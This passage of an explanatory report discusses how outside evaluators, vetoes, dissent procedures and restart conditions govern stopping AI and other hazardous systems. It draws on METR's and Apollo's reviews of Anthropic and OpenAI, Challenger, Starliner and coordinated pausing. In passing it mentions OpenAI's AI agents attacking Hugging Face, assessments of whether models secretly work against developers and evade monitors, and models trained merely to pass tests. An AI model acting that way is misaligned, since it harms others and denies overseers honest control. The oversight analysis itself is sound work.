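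The record of public use did not yet exist on release day. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, when the model was already widely available. A committee deciding before the release would have had a weaker case to consider.

METR's verdict is hard to count as either a pass or an objection. Prifti and colleagues' program counted warnings as passes, which made its four approval policies identical, and a release committee could make the same mistake with a verdict like METR's. Before release, a cautious committee should treat "probably safe, but the evidence does not show it" as an objection that the developer can answer with better evidence. Once a model is in use and has a good record, the same verdict may justify only further tests.

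METR also questioned whether full automation of AI research was the right thing for Anthropic to ask about. Progress could accelerate dramatically without it. For example, AI systems might run and analyse every experiment while people still choose the overall direction of research.

### How close is 1.97 to two?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve at twice the baseline pace, making two years' worth of progress in one year. It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

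In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. It then invited METR to examine the claim, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

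Anthropic and METR disagreed less than this may suggest. Anthropic had written that its indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of the report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

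The difference between 1.97 and two is also much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the underlying index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier years may have been unusually slow.

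Because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, the decision depends on the burden of proof. A developer that acts only when the acceleration is clearly above two would do nothing, while one that acts unless it is clearly below two would act. A developer should choose between these rules before it sees the estimate, according to how bad each error would be. Reactor engineers avoid arguments at the limit by placing the setpoint some distance before it.

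Some of the disagreement came from using different data. Anthropic's published figure for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. In informal polls, some employees gave much higher estimates, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

METR's staff did not fully agree either. Ajeya Cotra read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She was judging the autumn, while the researchers who leaned the other way were judging July. If METR had reported only a pass or an objection, readers would not have known how close its researchers thought the question was.

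On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, the safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anyone who applies such a threshold needs to know whether it covers a single model or the direction of the company's research.

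Zinner says the company's plans at the threshold include closer monitoring of its AI development, ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models pursue unintended goals. The argument over 1.97 was therefore mainly about when to begin stronger precautions. Taking precautions unnecessarily does much less harm than stopping unnecessarily, which is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for precautions.

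### What outside evaluators may publish

If an objection can't be published, it can influence only the developer. METR reviewed the February report under terms that allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information and to veto publication, but Anthropic did neither. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered several developers, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what non-public information could appear in the public one.

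METR had much more access in its study of Anthropic's acceleration, but the redactions were much heavier. Over 11 weeks, METR saw results from unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

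Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against showing the same evidence to a second evaluator, who could check METR's interpretation and tell the public whether the two agreed.

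On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so in principle several outsiders could examine the same question.

The evaluators have different financial relationships with the company. METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would make evaluators less afraid of losing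 a client after an objection, and that fear is one common cause of shared errors.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Outside researchers investigated OpenAI earlier, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The team, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Reviewers who rely on AI agents this way may also repeat errors that many models share.

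On 16 November, OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organisations. It published the areas each would examine, and some of the assessors published their terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms announced |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
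| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring systems | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training | Uses models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

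In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, so badly chosen rewards can teach it bad behaviour. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can examine versions of the model saved at different points in training and records of what the model did.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Evidence against one claim can cast doubt on another. For example, if Apollo found a real attempt in internal use, it would also have to ask why strong tests had not provoked one.

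The four organisations mostly examine different things, so OpenAI should treat a serious objection from any one of them as enough to delay whatever it concerns. It also means that two assessors rarely have the chance to disagree about the same question. Apollo and METR overlap most, since both look for harmful behaviour by models. If OpenAI gave them the same sample of records and asked for separate verdicts, it could learn how often one notices a problem the other misses.

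*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which cover some conflicts between the assessor and the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The terms for conversations with employees are stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This at least lets readers distinguish missing evidence from a finding of no problems, unlike the stall warning on Air France 447, which stopped sounding when it lost its data.

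### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every leading AI company to use several evaluation organisations, and to allow and encourage them to disclose how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's employees. Readers could then see the disagreements as well as the final conclusion.

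Under the letter's proposals, evaluators would also have prompt, unfiltered communication with a company's board. This could matter more than publication when a release is days away, because a board can act immediately. Other conditions include access equal to that of highly privileged employees, candid one-to-one conversations with staff, protection from retaliation and no payment that depends on the findings. Companies could still redact material, but only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

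Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September, but critics quickly pointed out that the November programme offered less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

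Approval lists can matter even when a company isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose five of 100 employees know about a problem, and an assessor interviews 15 people chosen at random. The chance of reaching at least one of the five is about 56%. If the company instead chooses the 15 people it considers most relevant, and its managers have overlooked the problem, the chance may be zero. Access to internal messages would give the assessor another way to find the five.

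Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI than independent assessment.

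OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Companies can start from one set of proposed terms, a standard called AEF-1. According to the open letter, a few evaluations had already adopted it. The programme is only a first phase, and its first reports will be better evidence of how much the restrictions matter. It will be useful to see whether any of them contains a finding that OpenAI disputes.

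### A pause without an objection

Anthropic has since delayed its next model without citing any outside objection. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training from November to January and put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting misuse. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a critical article that reproduces his post, reports that no safety incident prompted the training delay. Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

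Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that pauses alone bears most of the commercial loss if the pause proves unnecessary, while everyone benefits if it prevents a disaster. This gives each company a reason to set its threshold for stopping too high.

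Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model work on future models, except for safety research. That is too short for an outside review like METR's, which took about nine weeks for the February report and 11 for the study of acceleration. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend. The agency could then overrule a developer, but only on whether a model may help build its successors.

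## Who may stop a system, and what allows it to restart?

Amodei's proposal would give a government agency some of the authority that AI developers now hold. Any organisation with several checks must also decide who has the authority to stop its system. It can let any single check do so, have a panel vote, or leave the decision to an executive who treats the checks as advice.

In the running example, letting any one of the three checks stop the system produces 14.3% false stops and 0.1% misses. A majority vote produces 0.7% false stops and 2.8% misses. The effect of letting an executive overrule stops depends on what the executive knows. Suppose an executive reviews every stop under the one-objection rule and overrules one in ten, choosing no better than chance. Misses then rise to 10.1%, while false stops fall only to 12.8%. A single check with no executive would do better, with 10% misses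 and 5% false stops.

Executives can make better decisions than the checks alone would if they know things the checks don't measure, such as how much harm a delay would do or how good the fallback is. But an executive who is responsible for the schedule feels the effects of an unnecessary stop immediately, while failing to stop an unsafe system may harm other people much later. If executives have to write down their reasons each time they overrule a check, others can later find out how often they were right.

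### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this example to show that when anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic judgement prevails. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

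In their model, an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. Then:

Chance that at least one person acts = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a person deciding alone acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The group's highest estimate moves further above the truth as the group grows, even though its average estimate gets closer to it.

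A veto produces the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic judgement prevails. A release with a true value of +1 will be blocked about half the time if any one of four people can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can block a resolution.

Giving each safety check a veto can still be right when missing a danger would be harmful enough. In the model, each person judges the overall value of the action, whereas a safety check usually tests only whether the system is dangerous. Someone still has to account for the harm of a miss, and a veto for each check can be a way to do that. But if reviewers have already weighed that harm against the benefits of release, giving each of them a veto makes the group more cautious than any of them intended. The model also assumes that everyone is judging the same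 thing, so it does not apply to reviewers who each cover a different hazard.

The unilateralist's curse can cause too many stops and too many releases at the same time. Vetoes inside a company can cause the excess stops, while competition between companies causes the excess releases, because only one company has to misjudge a dangerous model as safe.

One remedy is for anyone who can act alone to consider what it would mean if everyone else disagreed, because their decision changes the outcome only in that case. In the running example, a reviewer's objection alone implies a 27% chance that the system is unsafe, but the chance falls to 0.4% if the reviewer assumes that the other two passed it. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing evidence or accepting a majority vote. In their model with five people, majority voting comes close to the best possible result. Someone who loses the vote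 can still hold and express the minority view.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that acting alone has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that strong pressure to conform may have held back too many people, in which case the curse partly corrected an existing bias. If safety reviewers are also afraid to object, a rule that discourages lone objections will make matters worse.

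### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and the engineers did not want to launch with them any colder.

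Their evidence was mixed, according to the Presidential Commission's report on the accident. The coldest launch had left the most soot behind an O-ring, a sign that hot gas had leaked past it, but a launch at 75°F had also left some. During a conference call, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concerns and said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

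Thiokol therefore had a veto in practice, but gave it up. Its staff left the call to talk among themselves for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. A senior vice president then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that the company returned to the call, described the evidence on temperature as inconclusive and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

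Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Moving the burden of proof reversed the decision, although the evidence had barely changed. Suppose the evidence had left a 10% chance of disaster. Nobody could have proved the launch either safe or unsafe. Under the expected-cost rule, NASA should have delayed if losing the Shuttle and its crew was at least nine times as bad as a delay.

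The objection also never reached the people in charge of the launch. NASA's booster manager had waived a formal restriction concerning the O-rings for six flights in a row, and the officials above him didn't know the restriction existed. His superior, who was on the call, decided not to tell those officials about Thiokol's concerns. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

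### NASA's formal dissent process

NASA has a procedure, called *Formal Dissent*, for taking objections to higher management. It grew out of a recommendation by the board that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains how it works at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Specialists in engineering, safety and medicine serve as *technical authorities*, who oversee projects but do not report to the project managers. Anyone, however junior, can ask one of them to start a Formal Dissent against a decision.

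Under NASA's rules, the two sides first agree on what the dispute is, and each sets out the risks as it sees them. A manager then decides, and a dissenter can appeal through successive levels up to the head of the agency. The rules forbid retribution.

This process gives the dissenter a review but no veto, so an executive still decides. It addresses one failure in the Challenger case, because a project manager can no longer keep an objection from higher management. It does less about the burden of proof, because dissenters have to bring a well-supported argument based on data, and Boisjoly had already presented all the data he had. The other side must now describe the risks too, which helps.

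NASA staff can file a Formal Dissent only after someone has made a decision. In 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the International Space Station with two people on board, and NASA spent the summer debating whether the astronauts should return in it. When rumours of formal dissents spread, officials replied that there was no decision yet to dissent from, The Space Review reports. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty, which officials called a unanimous decision. But witnesses later told investigators that colleagues had ignored dissenting views and berated safety engineers, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. A unanimous decision reached after arguments like that is weak evidence that nobody had doubts.

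It is hard to tell how often dissent procedures change a decision. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels across US government agencies, found few public cases in which a channel had changed one. But some successes may never become public, and managers may make better decisions because they expect dissent.

### Repeating a check until it passes

After a check has stopped a system, people who want it running again may repeat the check. In the running example, one check passes an unsafe system 10% of the time. If the operator can try three times and needs only one pass, an unsafe system gets through with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. With ten tries, the probability rises to 65%.

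With three tries, the system stays off only if the check objects every time, which is in effect the three-objection rule. A rule that is strict on paper can therefore be very weak in practice.

If staff keep only the latest result, the final report could look the same for a system that passed its only check and one that drew two objections before passing a third check. The first system has a 0.2% chance of being unsafe, while the second has a 41% chance if its three results are independent.

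Repeating a check is legitimate if the operator decides in advance how many times to run it and counts every result. The operator could also require stronger evidence to clear an objection than to raise one. Suppose a single check screens every system, and a system that fails can restart only if two new, independent checks both pass it. The miss rate is then 10.9%, barely more than with one check alone, and the false-stop rate falls from 5% to about 0.5%.

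### Conditions for restarting

Before restarting a nuclear reactor after an unplanned shutdown, US plant staff carry out a *post-trip review* to establish what happened and whether the safety equipment worked. This matters because a failure can go unnoticed, as one did at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983. On 25 February, an automatic shutdown signal failed to open the circuit breakers that cut power to the control rods, and operators had to shut down the reactor by hand. Staff then discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had shut down the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, and the plant had restarted with the fault still present.

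After the automatic protection failed twice at Salem, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants to set out in advance how they review a shutdown and who can authorise a restart. Staff have to compare the recorded sequence of events with what should have happened. The Salem reactor had shut down safely both times, so the failures could be found only in the detailed records.

Finding the cause is the most important condition for restarting, because otherwise a repair may remove only the symptom. *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter to NASA staff from the agency's head, describes how investigations of Starliner's thruster failures fell short. Ten thrusters shut down on its first uncrewed test flight in 2019, and three on the next one in 2022. The investigations often stopped at the immediate cause, got that cause wrong or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly".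 On the crewed flight in 2024, several thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily could not fully control its movement. NASA had planned a mission of eight to 14 days, but the capsule stayed in space for 93.

A repaired system also needs to pass more checks than a new one. In the running example, a system that has drawn one objection has a 27% chance of being unsafe. Suppose engineers attempt a repair that has a 50% chance of working. If the system then passes a new, independent check, it still has a 1.6% chance of being unsafe, more than seven times the chance for a system that passed at the first attempt. Passing a second independent check reduces the chance to just under 0.2%. If engineers change nothing, the system must pass three checks to reach that level.

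This calculation works only if the new checks are independent of both the repair and the check that led to the suspension. If engineers repair a system by adjusting it until it passes a test, they can't use that test as evidence that the repair worked. The people who stopped the system should write down which checks it must pass, and at what level, before anyone sees the new results. If they discover a new danger, they can add a check, but they should not drop one because the system failed it.

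The operator can then return the system to service in stages. Suppose a program handles 100,000 requests a day and a remaining fault affects one in 2,000. If the operator sends the program only 1% of requests for a week, the fault has a 97% chance of appearing at least once and will affect three or four requests on average. At full scale, it would affect about 350 in the same week. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 would probably not appear during the trial week, so a staged return can't replace the other conditions. Lu adds that operators of AI agents should check the configuration and any saved data the agent will reuse, because stored instructions can restart the behaviour that led to the stop.

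### Coordinated pausing by AI developers

If one AI developer discovers a dangerous ability in its model, other developers may be about to create the same ability in theirs. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon.
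2. If a model fails, its developer pauses training and release of that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, possibly with help from auditors.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a set safety threshold.

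Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter threshold for resuming than for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. The calculation for repaired systems supports this. Alaga and Schuett also describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority.

| Version | Who monitors the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
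| Pausing agreement | The other developers, under a contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that works for all the developers | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were closest to the voluntary version, which Alaga and Schuett consider the easiest to introduce but the least desirable. They think the mutual auditor is the best compromise for now and that governments should eventually require pausing. They acknowledge that the scheme's benefits have no empirical support yet.

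Antitrust law is a serious obstacle, because competitors who agree to stop work may be illegally restricting competition. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could make separate commitments or communicate only through an auditor, but they are not antitrust lawyers and recommend getting a legal opinion. Enforcement is also difficult, because a developer with a very profitable model could break its contract and pay the penalty. The penalty would therefore have to rise with revenue.

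Developers might also train their models to pass the tests without making the models safer. Secret test questions would make this harder. An auditor would need to confirm that the released model is the one it tested. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that the GPT-4 it released differed from the version outsiders had tested.

A pause may also achieve less than it appears to. Some safety techniques make models more capable, so development could continue under the name of safety research. Developers could save up improvements during the pause and combine them afterwards, causing a sudden jump in ability. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the computing power and data available for research during a pause. In 2023, they thought the concern that Chinese companies would catch up was overblown, partly because those companies were further behind and had limited access to advanced chips.

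Companies could misuse the scheme against each other. A company that is behind might trigger a pause to catch up, and one that is ahead might trigger one to hold back its rivals. Transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers would make such misuse riskier.

Even if everyone is honest, any one failed test can pause the whole industry under this scheme. Suppose six developers each test four models a year, all the models are safe, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly failing. The chance of at least one needless pause that year is 71%, or 21% if the tests wrongly fail only 1% of safe models. Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare for this reason, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model, and they leave open where to set the threshold. A quick confirmatory test by a second auditor, before other developers have to pause, could prevent many needless pauses but would also let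 some dangerous models through.

### When nobody finds the cause

Every suspension needs a deadline, and the operator has to decide in advance what happens if the investigation isn't finished by then. If the system automatically restarts or permanently shuts down, whoever prefers that outcome can get it by waiting or by delaying the investigation. It is usually better to keep the system suspended and refer the decision to someone more senior or more independent, who can set a new deadline, approve a limited restart or close the system down.

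Restarting a system without fully explaining a fault can be reasonable if engineers can test whether the fault is present, as they could before the first Shuttle launch. The Shuttle's timing fault had a 1 in 67 chance of occurring each time the computers started, so one clean restart was almost no evidence that engineers had removed its cause. They would have needed about 200 clean starts in a row to be 95% confident that the fault had become any rarer. With the test, they could rule it out for that flight without knowing exactly how it arose. The Starliner investigators had no such test for the thrusters, and another safe flight could not show that the next one would be safe.

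If there is no such test, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Those who want to restart a system should normally bear that burden if nobody depends on the system yet, because waiting does little harm and they usually have the best access to the evidence. If people rely on the system and the fallback is dangerous, a long suspension needs justification too. The operator can make the burden explicit by stating the highest acceptable probability that the system is unsafe.

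Whoever judges the evidence should have no stake in the result. Isaacman writes that NASA's Commercial Crew Program at first investigated its own Starliner flight, and that witnesses often thought the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. He has since put the burden of proof on those who want to fly it. NASA will not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers have understood and corrected the technical causes and shown that the propulsion system meets its requirements. Michigan Public (2026) reported that engineers had still not found the root cause when he announced this in February 2026.
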